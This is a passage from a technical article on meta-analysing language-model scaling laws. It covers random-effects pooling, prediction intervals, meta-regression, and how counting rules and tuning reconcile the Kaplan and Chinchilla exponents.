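| Test of success | Size of the miss on larger models | Shape of the curve | Size of the miss on larger models |

An average score can be predictable even when the scores on individual tasks are not, because tasks that score above their forecasts offset tasks that score below. If the forecast errors on 17 tasks were independent and about equally large, the error on their average would typically be about a quarter as large. Gadre's result and the critics' count can therefore both be right. The average is less useful for forecasting a single ability, such as writing working code.

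The Apple results partly support the critics on the value of loss as a predictor. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a two-stage method, which predicts a loss-like measure from compute and then accuracy from that measure. In one comparison, the two versions of this method missed by 6.4% and 6.7% on average, while their direct law missed by 2.0%. They attribute the larger misses to first-stage errors that grow in the second stage. Within their single recipe, however, loss and accuracy were closely related (R² above 0.95 for most of the measures they tried). The reversals the critics found came from comparing models trained on different data.

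Training data also affected the Apple results. When the team trained models on C4 alone, the models scored around chance on code and mathematics, and only eight tasks rose more than 10 points above chance. The equation fitted those eight well. The count of predictable tasks would have been lower with C4 than with the original mixture, which included code and mathematics, even though the rest of the recipe was the same.

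The two studies also cover different ranges of scale. Gadre's model with 6.9 billion parameters took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, close to the point where Krajewski's team at Apple stopped fitting and started predicting. Most of Gadre's models were far smaller, so they were more likely to score near chance. Krajewski's team left near-chance runs out of most fits and says extrapolation becomes reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. The same task can therefore show no trend among Gadre's models but be predictable among Krajewski's.

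The studies differ most in what they count as predictable. The critics put S-shaped curves in the breakthrough category, among the 28 irregular tasks, but Krajewski's equation produces an S-shaped curve, so the same task could count against predictability in one study and for it in the other. Some of the jumps may also come from the scoring metric. The critics would also call a task trendless if every model guessed on it, even though its scores would be very easy to forecast.

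In a later paper, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including the critics Lourie and Cho, trained a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks. Its forecasts missed by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 points for logistic curves based on the loss. These figures are not directly comparable with Apple's, because the network saw the first 20% of a training run and forecast the rest of the same run, but they suggest that misses of a few points are common even across many tasks. On models with different architectures and training data, the logistic curves missed by about four times as much as on new runs of familiar models, which supports the critics' view that a fit from one setup may fail in another.

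Hu and colleagues also show why a small error should be compared with a baseline. On MMLU, the logistic curves had an average error of 3.6 points, but always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of only 3.9 points, because the scores didn't vary much. An error of two points is impressive only if the score could easily have moved by much more.

### What a vote count can settle

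A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that downstream performance always improves smoothly with the loss, and Lourie, Hu and Cho supply plenty. They are right to advise checking each task for a predictable trend before relying on one. The 39% figure is much weaker evidence about how often tasks are predictable in general. Yet the 2026 paper by Lourie and colleagues cites it as showing that "as little as 39% of tasks scale reliably", without mentioning which tasks or models it came from.

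One problem with counting predictable tasks is that the count depends on how much error the analyst allows. In the Apple results, the simple law predicts 11 of the 12 benchmarks to within 10% in relative terms, but only seven to within 5%. It predicts eight to within two percentage points, including LBPP, which fails both relative limits.

Vote counting also discards the size of each result. The simple law had the smaller average miss on six benchmarks and the flexible curve on the other six, so a vote count gives a tie. But across all twelve, the simple law missed by an average of 2.03 points and the flexible curve by 2.54, mainly because the flexible curve did much worse on a few benchmarks, such as ARC-Easy.

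The count also ignores how precisely each task was measured. Of the 46 tasks, 15 have fewer than 300 questions and two have only 32. On a four-option test with 32 questions, a model that guesses has a standard error of nearly eight percentage points, so scores near chance would scatter widely even if ability improved smoothly. In an extreme case, performance on all 46 tasks could improve smoothly, but the count would still be 18 if noise hid the trend in the other 28. More training runs, longer tests or better tuning of the small models might move some tasks from the "noisy" and "trendless" categories to the predictable one.

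Even if we ignore these problems, 46 is a small sample. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion p from n cases, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With 18 successes in 46 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%, so the data don't rule out that a small majority of tasks are predictable, even in a setup exactly like Gadre's.

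This interval assumes that the 46 tasks are independent random draws from some larger population, but they are neither independent nor random. Gadre's team took them from an existing test suite, and 15 come from a single collection, BIG-bench. The list includes HellaSwag twice and MMLU twice, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. It also includes two versions of the same arithmetic test, one with spaces and one without. Mistakes in shared software can also affect the results. One version of the suite had wrong answers for SIQA, a test of social reasoning, and Gadre's team used that version for at least some of their experiments.

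A more serious problem is that all 46 results come from the same training runs. If those runs were too small, badly tuned for some kinds of task or trained on too little code, many tasks would look irregular together. The formula for correlated checkpoints, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives a rough estimate of how many independent tasks the 46 are equivalent to. If the outcomes for any two tasks have a correlation of only 0.1, the 46 tasks carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 15% to 70%. At a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much as two. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Adding more tasks wouldn't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.1 even thousands would carry no more information than 10 independent ones.

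In a meta-analysis, Gadre's results count as one study with 46 related outcomes, and Apple's as one study with 12. Both teams have released their evaluation results, so a reviewer could hold out the largest models, fit the same equation to every task in both studies, and record the size and direction of each prediction error. The six benchmarks that the studies share would be the obvious place to start.

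## Random-effects pooling and the variation between model families

Unlike a vote count, pooling uses the size and precision of each result. In an invented example, a reviewer refits the results of six model families on one benchmark. The corrected logit slopes are 0.9, 1.1, 0.5, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.7 per tenfold increase in compute, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average slope is 0.8. Two families are one standard error from that average, but the other four are three or six away. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large, so the reviewer needs a statistical model in which the true slopes differ.

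### The random-effects model and its weights

The random-effects model splits each observed slope into three parts:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

Here y_i is the observed slope of family i, and μ is the mean of the distribution of true slopes across families. The family's true slope minus μ is u_i, and its variance, τ², is the between-study variance. The sampling error e_i has variance s_i², the square of the family's standard error. Analysts usually assume that u_i and e_i follow normal distributions. *Meta-analysis with the glmmTMB R package* (Williams, McGillycuddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as a convenience and not a strict requirement.

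A fixed-effect analysis leaves out u_i and so treats the six slopes as six estimates of one number. It weights each family by 1/s_i², which makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible, according to *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the handbook of the medical-review organisation Cochrane. A random-effects analysis uses 1/(s_i² + τ²) instead.

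In the example all the standard errors are equal, so both methods weight the families equally and give an average of 0.8. The results differ when one family has a much smaller standard error. Suppose the developer of the family with a slope of 1.4 used a far longer test, which cut the slope's standard error to 0.02. The fixed-effect analysis would then give that family 83% of the weight. The pooled slope would be 1.28, with a 95% interval of 1.24 to 1.32, which lies above the slopes of all five other families. A random-effects analysis would give the precise family 17% of the weight and a pooled slope of 0.81. The random-effects result is more sensible, because measuring one family very precisely reveals little about the others.

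According to Cochrane training slides (2022), random-effects models give small studies relatively more weight than fixed-effect models do, and the two methods give different results when a study's result is related to its size. If small, noisy scaling studies tended to report steeper slopes, that bias would affect a random-effects average more.

### Estimating the between-study variance

To calculate the random-effects weights, the reviewer needs an estimate of τ². The usual starting point is Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances from the fixed-effect mean m, each multiplied by its fixed-effect weight w_i = 1/s_i²:

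Q = Σ w_i (y_i − m)²

If all k families had the same true slope, Q would average about k − 1, or 5 here. The squared distances in the example add up to 0.92, and each weight is 100, so Q is 92. Chance alone would produce a Q above 11.1 only 5% of the time.

The DerSimonian–Laird method, which Ding used for the tabular exponents, converts the excess into a variance:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σ w_i − Σ w_i² / Σ w_i)

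The numerator is 87 and the denominator is 500, so τ² is 0.174. Its square root, τ, is about 0.42 and is the standard deviation of the true slopes. If the formula gives a negative number, the analyst sets τ² to zero.

Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) estimates τ² as the value that makes the observed scatter most probable, adjusting for the fact that the mean is estimated from the same data. Ordinary maximum likelihood lacks this adjustment, so its estimates are too low on average when there are few families. In the example it gives 0.143, while REML gives 0.174, the same as DerSimonian–Laird because the standard errors are equal.

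The two methods can give different values of τ² when some families are measured more precisely than others. In the version with one very precise family, DerSimonian–Laird gives 0.289 and REML gives 0.180, although the six slopes haven't changed. The estimates differ because DerSimonian–Laird measures distances from the fixed-effect mean, which the precise family has raised to 1.28.

In medical reviews, the more common error is to underestimate τ². Veroniki and McKenzie (2024), in *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*, warn that DerSimonian–Laird often does this when there are few studies. In a review of acupuncture for period pain, it estimated τ² at 1.43, while REML estimated it at 2.82. RevMan, Cochrane's software for reviews, now uses REML by default. Deeks and colleagues call DerSimonian–Laird the simplest random-effects method and note that others have better statistical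 properties.

Six families are too few for any estimator to measure τ² precisely, though. The Q-profile method, which RevMan offers, finds the values of τ² that are compatible with the observed scatter. In the example, its 95% interval for τ² runs from 0.06 to 1.10, so the standard deviation of the true slopes could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.05. A reviewer who reports only the estimate of 0.42 leaves out this fourfold range in the standard deviation.

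### Three intervals for three questions

The same six slopes support three quite different 95% intervals.

| Interval | Range | What it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect interval for the mean | 0.72 to 0.88 | What is the average slope of these six families? |
| Random-effects interval for the mean, with Hartung–Knapp | 0.35 to 1.25 | What is the average slope in the population these families represent? |
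| Prediction interval | −0.46 to 2.06 | What might the true slope of a new family be? |

The fixed-effect interval uses a standard error of 1/√Σw_i, or 0.041. Deeks and colleagues note that a fixed-effect result can be interpreted without assuming a shared effect, and here it describes the average slope of these six families. The interval does not reflect how much that average might have differed with six other families. It is often presented as the range for a single slope that all families share, but the Q test has already ruled out a shared slope.

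The random-effects interval does account for this. Its standard error is 0.175, more than four times larger. The older method multiplies it by 1.96, the value for a normal distribution, and gives 0.46 to 1.14. That interval is too narrow with only a few studies, because it treats the estimate of τ² as if it were exact. The Hartung–Knapp correction makes two changes. It calculates the standard error from the observed scatter, using the random-effects weights w_i* and the random-effects mean M:

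SE² = Σ w_i* (y_i − M)² / ((k − 1) Σ w_i*)

It also replaces 1.96 with the larger multiplier from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For six families the multiplier is 2.57, which widens the interval to 0.35–1.25. The first change makes no difference in the example because the standard errors are equal.

The correction also has weaknesses. If the reviewer had only two families, with slopes of 0.5 and 0.9, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval would run from −1.84 to 3.24. When the estimate of τ² is zero, the corrected interval can be narrower than the ordinary one. Veroniki and McKenzie show this with a review of alcohol programmes, in which the corrected interval was −0.77 to −0.14 and the ordinary one was −0.95 to 0.04. RevMan therefore uses the ordinary interval when τ² is zero, and shows both when there are only two studies.

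A prediction interval adds the variation between families to the uncertainty about the mean:

M ± t √(τ² + SE²)

The square root is 0.452. With k − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom, t is 2.78 and the interval runs from −0.46 to 2.06. RevMan uses k − 1 degrees of freedom, which would give −0.36 to 1.96. The choice of degrees of freedom matters less than the assumption that true slopes follow a normal distribution, which six families are too few to check. All six observed slopes are positive, so the negative end of the interval comes from that assumption and the small number of families, and isn't evidence of inverse scaling.

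Testing the same six families on more questions would narrow the fixed-effect interval towards a point but hardly change the random-effects interval for the mean or the prediction interval. Adding families would eventually narrow the random-effects interval for the mean to a point as well, but the prediction interval would settle at about 1.96τ either side of the mean, or roughly 0 to 1.6 if τ stayed at 0.42. Forecasting the slope of an untested family requires the prediction interval, although many reviews report only the interval for the mean.

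### What a high I squared leaves out

I squared is the estimated share of the observed variation that is not sampling error:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

In the example, I² is 87/92, or 95%. RevMan calculates it as τ²/(τ² + s²), where s² is a typical sampling variance, and gets the same answer here. I² can't measure how widely the slopes differ because, as this formula shows, it depends on the precision of the studies as well as on the spread of the true slopes.

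Suppose the six slopes were 0.81, 0.83, 0.77, 0.86, 0.74 and 0.79, each with a standard error of 0.01. Q would still be 92 and I² 95%, but τ would be only 0.042 and the prediction interval would run from 0.67 to 0.93, which most forecasters would consider close agreement. Conversely, if τ stayed at 0.42 but the standard errors rose to 0.4, I² would fall to about 52%, even though the families would differ as much as before.

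This is a particular problem for AI evaluations, because large test sets make sampling errors tiny. For the sentiment-analysis studies pooled in *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, Q was about 518,000. Differences between studies account for 71% of the variation and differences within studies for 29%, which leaves almost nothing for sampling error, as is nearly inevitable with such large test sets. Converting the between-study variance back into accuracies is more informative. It implies that about 95% of studies would have a typical accuracy between 54% and 97%.

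The textbook chapter *Mistakes Related to Heterogeneity* argues that only the standard deviation and the prediction interval directly show how much effects vary. A Cochrane training presentation warns that I² is also uncertain when there are few studies. In the six-family example, the limits of the Q-profile interval correspond to I² values of 86% and 99%. Both would count as high, but the standard deviation is four times as large at the upper limit as at the lower.

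### Several families on several benchmarks

Real scaling studies usually test each family on several benchmarks, which produces several related slopes per family. Williams and colleagues set out the standard multilevel model, in which effect i belongs to study j:

y_ij = μ + u_j + m_ij + e_ij

For scaling data, j could be a model family and i a benchmark. The term u_j raises or lowers all of a family's slopes together, and m_ij is what remains for one benchmark. This model treats benchmarks as nested within families, as if each family had its own set. In practice many families take the same tests, so a crossed model is more suitable:

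y_jb = μ + u_j + v_b + m_jb + e_jb

The new term v_b is specific to benchmark b and shared by all model families tested on it. If a benchmark has steep slopes in every family because its questions are about equally hard, the crossed model captures this with v_b. A nested model would treat the steep slopes as unrelated deviations in each family.

A prediction interval for a new family on a familiar benchmark should include the variances of u_j and m_jb. For a new family on a new benchmark, it should also include the variance of v_b, which makes it wider. A single τ² isn't enough for both cases, so the reviewer has to decide what is new in the case they want to predict.

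Shared questions also make the sampling errors correlated. Williams and colleagues handle this with a matrix of variances and covariances, and assume a correlation of 0.6 in one of their examples. If the errors of the six slopes had that correlation, the standard error of the fixed-effect mean would double from 0.041 to 0.082, but the estimate of τ² would rise only from 0.174 to 0.180. The Hartung–Knapp correction wouldn't account for this, because an error that shifts all six slopes by the same amount doesn't increase their scatter.

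Analysts who have the models' scores can fit them all at once instead of calculating slopes separately. The fit gives each family and benchmark its own starting level (a random intercept) and its own response to scale (a random slope). If they have the individual answers, they can also model the probability of a correct answer directly.

### Slope variation on an open leaderboard

The largest analysis of this kind, by Hardy and colleagues, covers more than 4,000 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It uses scores on six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (a mix of hard tasks), MATH Level 5, GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). A regression predicts each score from the logarithm of the model's parameter count, with random intercepts and slopes for the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, its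 architecture, its deployment type (such as fine-tuned for chat), and combinations of these features.

The standard deviation of the slopes was 94% of the mean slope. Hardy and colleagues also express this as a reliability of 0.53, which is the squared mean slope divided by the sum of that square and the slope variance. A reliability of 1 would mean the same slope everywhere. In the six-family example, the standard deviation is 52% of the mean and the reliability is 0.79, so slopes on the leaderboard vary considerably more relative to their mean. If the leaderboard slopes followed a normal distribution, about one combination in seven would have a negative slope.

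| Source of slope variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.30 |
| Contributor | 0.17 |
| Architecture | 0.13 |
| Deployment type | 0.03 |
| Combinations of these | 0.37 |

The benchmark is the largest single source of variation in the slope, accounting for 30% of the variance. Even so, the slope would still be hard to predict if the benchmark were known, because the standard deviation would fall only from 94% to about 79% of the mean. The combinations of factors together account for more of the variance than the benchmark does, which suggests that much of the variation is specific to particular pairings, such as one contributor's models on one architecture.

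These shares are uncertain, even though they are reported to two decimal places. The data include 878 groups of contributors but only six benchmarks, so the benchmark share is estimated from only six slopes, as τ² is in the invented example. Hardy and colleagues also advise against reading much into individual combinations, because many contain few models. When they allowed intercepts and slopes to be correlated, the slope variance for contributors more than doubled, although that version of the model did not fit properly.

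Some of the variation also comes from using raw scores. If most models score near the floor on a benchmark, the slope in percentage points will be shallow even if the models are improving steadily. Hardy and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on individual answers, which separated a general factor, an ability that helps on all six benchmarks, from skills specific to each one. The general factor rose strongly with model size, and its slope had a reliability of 0.97.

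The reliabilities of 0.53 for raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor measure different things, and Hardy and colleagues caution that they are not directly exchangeable. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that moving to a general factor removes nearly all the disagreement. The 0.53 describes how much slopes vary across benchmarks, contributors and other features. For the 0.97, the team repeatedly drew subsets of questions, refitted the model to the same leaderboard entries and measured how much the slope changed. The high value shows that the slope depends little on which questions they drew, but a new model family could still have a different slope.

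Measuring size by parameter count also limits the results. Ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute if the amount of training data stays the same, but a hundred times if the data grow in proportion, so these slopes can't be converted into slopes per tenfold compute without knowing how much data each model was trained on. Two models of equal size may have been trained on very different amounts of text, and the analysis would attribute any resulting difference in performance to features such as contributor or architecture. The leaderboard also consists of older open models, so its slope variation may not match that of current frontier families.

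### Family slopes in a multilingual test

*INCLUDE-2.0* (November 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of official model families. It contains more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. To analyze scale, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues used questions whose answers don't depend on a region, such as those about mathematics or physical laws. They asked each question in its original language and in English, and related the log-odds of a correct answer to the logarithm of parameter count. The regression gives each family its own intercept and slope, and includes terms for the difficulty of each language and, in the main version, each question.

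| Family | Number of models | Published slope | Slope per tenfold parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6 | 0.567 | 1.31 |
| Mistral | 2 | 0.415 | 0.96 |
| Llama | 2 | 0.340 | 0.78 |
| Qwen | 8 | 0.315 | 0.73 |
| Aya Expanse | 2 | 0.284 | 0.65 |
| Apertus | 2 | 0.079 | 0.18 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms, which fit the accuracies reported for the Llama models. The six published slopes have a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.16, or 48% of the mean. This relative variation is close to that in the invented example and about half that on the leaderboard. It is probably smaller than on the leaderboard partly because the analysis uses one benchmark and a handful of established developers.

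The average slope was 0.430, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.138 to 0.727. Without the terms for individual questions, it was 0.336, with an interval of 0.062 to 0.619. Both intervals exclude zero, so larger models do better on average. Treating the six slopes as exact and applying the prediction formula gives a range of −0.15 to 0.81, in the published units, for the slope of a new family. This range includes zero, so the evidence that the average slope is positive is much stronger than the evidence that any particular new family's slope would be.

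Four of the six slopes rest on only two models each. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it can't show whether the smaller model was unusually good or the larger one unusually bad. The regression has no term for these quirks of individual models, so they become part of the family's slope. Not every row represents a single recipe, either, since the Gemma models appear to include a 7-billion-parameter model from an earlier generation alongside several Gemma 3 models. Some of the variation in the table may therefore come from differences between individual models and generations. The next step would be to test more sizes per family.

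### Partial pooling and borrowed scaling laws

A developer with a new family often has only a few small models and a poor estimate of its slope. The developer could use that estimate alone, or ignore it and use the average of other families. Partial pooling combines the two:

estimated slope = B · y_i + (1 − B) · M, where B = τ² / (τ² + s_i²)

The factor B is the weight on the family's own data. In the six-family example it is 0.946, so partial pooling changes little. The slope of 1.4 becomes 1.37 and the slope of 0.2 becomes 0.23. A seventh family with an observed slope of 1.4 and a standard error of 0.5 would have a B of only 0.41, and its estimate would fall to 1.05. If we take M and τ² as known, its standard error would fall from 0.50 to 0.32.

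Partial pooling makes the new family's estimate more precise only if the family resembles a draw from the same population as the others. If its architecture scales unusually well, pooling will pull the estimate in the wrong direction until the developer has enough data to outweigh the other families. The estimate is also sensitive to error in τ². It would be 0.92 at the lower end of the Q-profile interval, where B is about 0.20, and 1.29 at the upper end, where B is 0.81.

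*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) tested a simpler form of borrowing. It collected training losses and other results for 485 models from more than 40 families, and found large differences between families in all five constants of the Chinchilla equation. It then fully pooled the two constants that describe the effect of parameter count, taking their values from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, and estimated the other three from the new family alone.

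The accuracy of the predictions depended on the model family. Extrapolating from the checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters predicted the loss of OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the error was 37% when extrapolating from a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from one with 13 billion and 15% from one with 30 billion. The method also worked poorly for T5-Pile, whose architecture differs from that of the other families.

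To judge these errors, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas surveyed earlier experiments and concluded that an error of about 4% was the best to expect, while forecasts with errors of up to 20% could still distinguish between many design choices. They also tested a baseline that assumes the large model will be no better than the small ones, and its error averaged 18% across families. Two of the three OPT forecasts had larger errors than that. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the contrast between OLMo and OPT shows the risk of treating a borrowed constant as exact.

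A full partial-pooling model would use the constants together with their between-family variances, so a forecast far beyond the available models would have a wide interval. It would also have to pool the constants jointly. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas found that A, the size of the parameter term, was closely related to that term's exponent across families, and that the two constants for data were similarly linked. Three combinations of the five constants accounted for more than 99% of their variation. Averaging each constant separately would ignore these links and could produce a curve unlike that of any real family.

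## Explaining differences by how the studies were done

The between-study variance measures how much the slopes of model families differ, but it doesn't explain why. To look for an explanation, the reviewer can use meta-regression. This means adding a moderator, such as how carefully each developer tuned the training settings, to the random-effects model and checking how much of the variance is left.

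### How meta-regression works

With one moderator, the random-effects model becomes:

y_i = μ + βx_i + u_i + e_i

Here x_i is the moderator's value for family i, and β is the expected change in the slope when x rises by one. The variance of u_i is now the part of τ² that the moderator doesn't account for. The share it does account for is:

R² = (τ² without the moderator − τ² with it) / τ² without the moderator

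The six invented families had slopes of 0.9, 1.1, 0.5, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.7, each with a standard error of 0.1. Suppose developers carefully tuned the models in the families with slopes of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 (x = 1) but not those in the other three (x = 0). The group averages are 1.13 and 0.47, so β is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 1.24. The between-study variance falls from 0.174 to 0.053, so tuning appears to explain 69% of it.

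With only six families, though, this could easily be a coincidence. There are ten ways to split six families into two groups of three, and one of them puts the three steepest slopes together. An irrelevant feature that divided the families evenly would separate the slopes this cleanly one time in ten. A reviewer who tried five such features would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one split this clean. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies per moderator, and few scaling questions have that many independent sets of training runs.

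Features of studies also tend to go together. A developer with a large budget may tune more, train bigger models and buy better data, and a regression can't separate their effects if they always occur together. The features also aren't assigned at random. Even when every study in a medical review is a randomised trial, comparing high-dose trials with low-dose ones is observational, because the trials may also have enrolled different patients. Comparing laboratories that tuned with laboratories that didn't is observational too.

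### What an average would do to Kaplan and Chinchilla

The conflict with the best-understood causes is between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents for the best model size (0.73 and 0.50), but meta-regression could not have resolved it. The two studies differed in how they counted parameters, how large their models were, which text they trained on and how they set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. With only two studies, any one of these differences would statistically explain all of the variance.

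Averaging the exponents would be no better. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the average exponent, 0.615, gives a model 70 times larger trained on 14 times as much data. Neither study supports that recommendation, since the Kaplan exponent gives a model 155 times larger and the Chinchilla exponent one 32 times larger. The Hartung–Knapp interval for the average runs from −0.85 to 2.08, although an exponent outside the range from 0 to 1 would mean that the best model or its training set shrinks as compute grows. Readers can at least see from the width of the interval that the average is very uncertain, but if one of the exponents is biased, the reviewer still needs to find and correct the bias.

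### Counting parameters in small models

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the gap to a counting rule. A language model has a table of embeddings, which turns each token into a list of numbers that the network can process. Kaplan's team left the embeddings out of their parameter and compute counts, and the Chinchilla team included them. The rule hardly matters for a large model, because the embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the network, while the rest of the network grows roughly as the width cubed. Pearce and Song therefore relate the total count to the count N without embeddings as follows:

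total = N + ωN^(1/3)

They estimated ω at 47,491 from the sizes of the Chinchilla models. They then rewrote the Chinchilla loss equation in terms of N and worked out how the best model size would grow with compute under Kaplan's counting rule. This growth no longer follows a single power law, so the table gives the exponent at four sizes, calculated from their formula and the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected.

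| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total | Exponent at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |

The exponent eventually settles at 0.51, close to the Chinchilla value. But Kaplan's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exponent is much higher across most of that range. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 model sizes in the range and fitted one power law to the best models. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the Chinchilla team's published constants.

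They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. From the same training runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The experiment would be weak evidence on its own, because the models are tiny and read only 16 tokens at a time, but its results match the calculation.

The counting rule also helps to explain a second conflict, over how fast the loss falls with compute. Kaplan's team reported an exponent of 0.057, while the Chinchilla equation gives 0.155 to 0.178 depending on the constants. Kaplan's equation has no term for irreducible loss, so its predicted loss falls toward zero as compute grows, which makes the exponent smaller. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's equation to their simulated curves under Kaplan's counting rule, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

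A reviewer could code the counting rule as a moderator, but a yes-or-no variable would not capture its effect, which depends on model size. The regression would need an interaction between the two, which would require even more studies. The rule is also correlated with subject matter. Pearce and Song list seven other papers that leave out embeddings, including all three on machine translation, and three that include them. Refitting every study with the same counting rule would avoid both problems.

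### Changing one setting at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues took a more compute-intensive approach in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They imitated Kaplan's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed it step by step until they got the Chinchilla result. This took more than 900 training runs on two text collections, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. In the table, the first two changes apply in all later rows, but the last row drops the third and keeps the learning rate constant after warmup. The last column shows the RefinedWeb fit extrapolated to the compute budget that the Chinchilla team used for its main model.

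| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Predicted best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Lower the learning rate during training | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

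The last layer converts the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left it out of their count along with the embeddings, perhaps because the two shared the same parameters. Leaving it out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest.

Warmup is the early part of training, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value. Kaplan's team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.57 billion tokens. With a small compute budget, the best stopping point often came before warmup ended or soon after, so small models needed extra tokens to get past warmup. This made the best amount of data too high at small budgets, so that amount grew slowly as budgets rose, and the best model size had to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues fixed this by giving each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

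The final change was to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the parameters. Kaplan's team used batches of about half a million tokens, so a small model with a small compute budget trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting separately for each model size. The predicted best size then came within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

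The Chinchilla team had suspected a different cause, namely that Kaplan's team had not matched the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run. Correcting this moved the exponent only from about 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decline in the learning rate. In Pearce and Song's small experiments, the exponent was 0.49 with either a constant learning rate or the Chinchilla team's schedule. A meta-regression might well have pointed to the learning-rate schedule as the explanation, because it did differ between the two studies.

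The amount credited to each change in such a sequence can depend on the order, but one comparison suggests that order matters little for tuning. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, which his team adjusted to the familiar 0.73 to account for the oversized batches. To imitate that adjustment, Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the long warmup and the old count, which gave 0.717. Tuning lowered their exponent by about 0.12 when it came first and by about 0.10 when it came after the other two corrections.

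Another possible weakness is that they chose the settings using runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, which could have favoured the Chinchilla answer. They checked their tuning results for this and expect the effect to be small.

### Tuning as a moderator

Hyperparameters are the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Lourie and colleagues think tuning them matters more than any other step in estimating a scaling law from small models. In their 2026 paper, they fitted the loss equation to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each scale. With four combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it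 was accurate.

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. Someone who tries four random combinations at each size therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one.

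Poor tuning can bias estimates of how much scale helps, as well as add noise, because it can hurt small models more than large ones. Suppose the best achievable losses are 4.0 for a small model and 3.0 for a large one, and poor tuning adds 0.3 to the first and 0.05 to the second. The measured improvement from scale is then 1.25 instead of 1.0. In Porian and colleagues' runs, tuning lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets and made little difference at larger ones. A reviewer who uses tuning effort as a moderator should therefore expect its effect to shrink as models grow.

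Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier explanations, because the studies measured different things. Lourie and colleagues judged how well the equation fitted the loss, while Pearce and Song, like Porian and colleagues, measured how fast the best model size grows with compute. Two counting rules can both give a good fit but produce different constants. In Pearce and Song's five-model experiment, changing the counting rule moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74 with the same training runs, so better tuning would not obviously have removed the difference.

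It is still unclear how much of the original gap each cause explains. Pearce and Song can derive an exponent of about 0.73 from the Chinchilla equation without any warmup problem, while Porian and colleagues attribute about 0.10 of the exponent to warmup. This may be partly because Pearce and Song simulated much smaller models, for which the counting rule matters more. It is also uncertain whether 0.50 holds for all training data. The AI company DeepSeek reported 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek trained its models on the same text more than once, but they haven't tested this.

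An exponent of 0.73 is still a poor guide for training large models, because the effect of the counting error shrinks as models grow and the exponent moves towards 0.5. A reviewer should either recalculate Kaplan's exponent on the same basis as the others or leave it out of the average.

### Many features and 92 models

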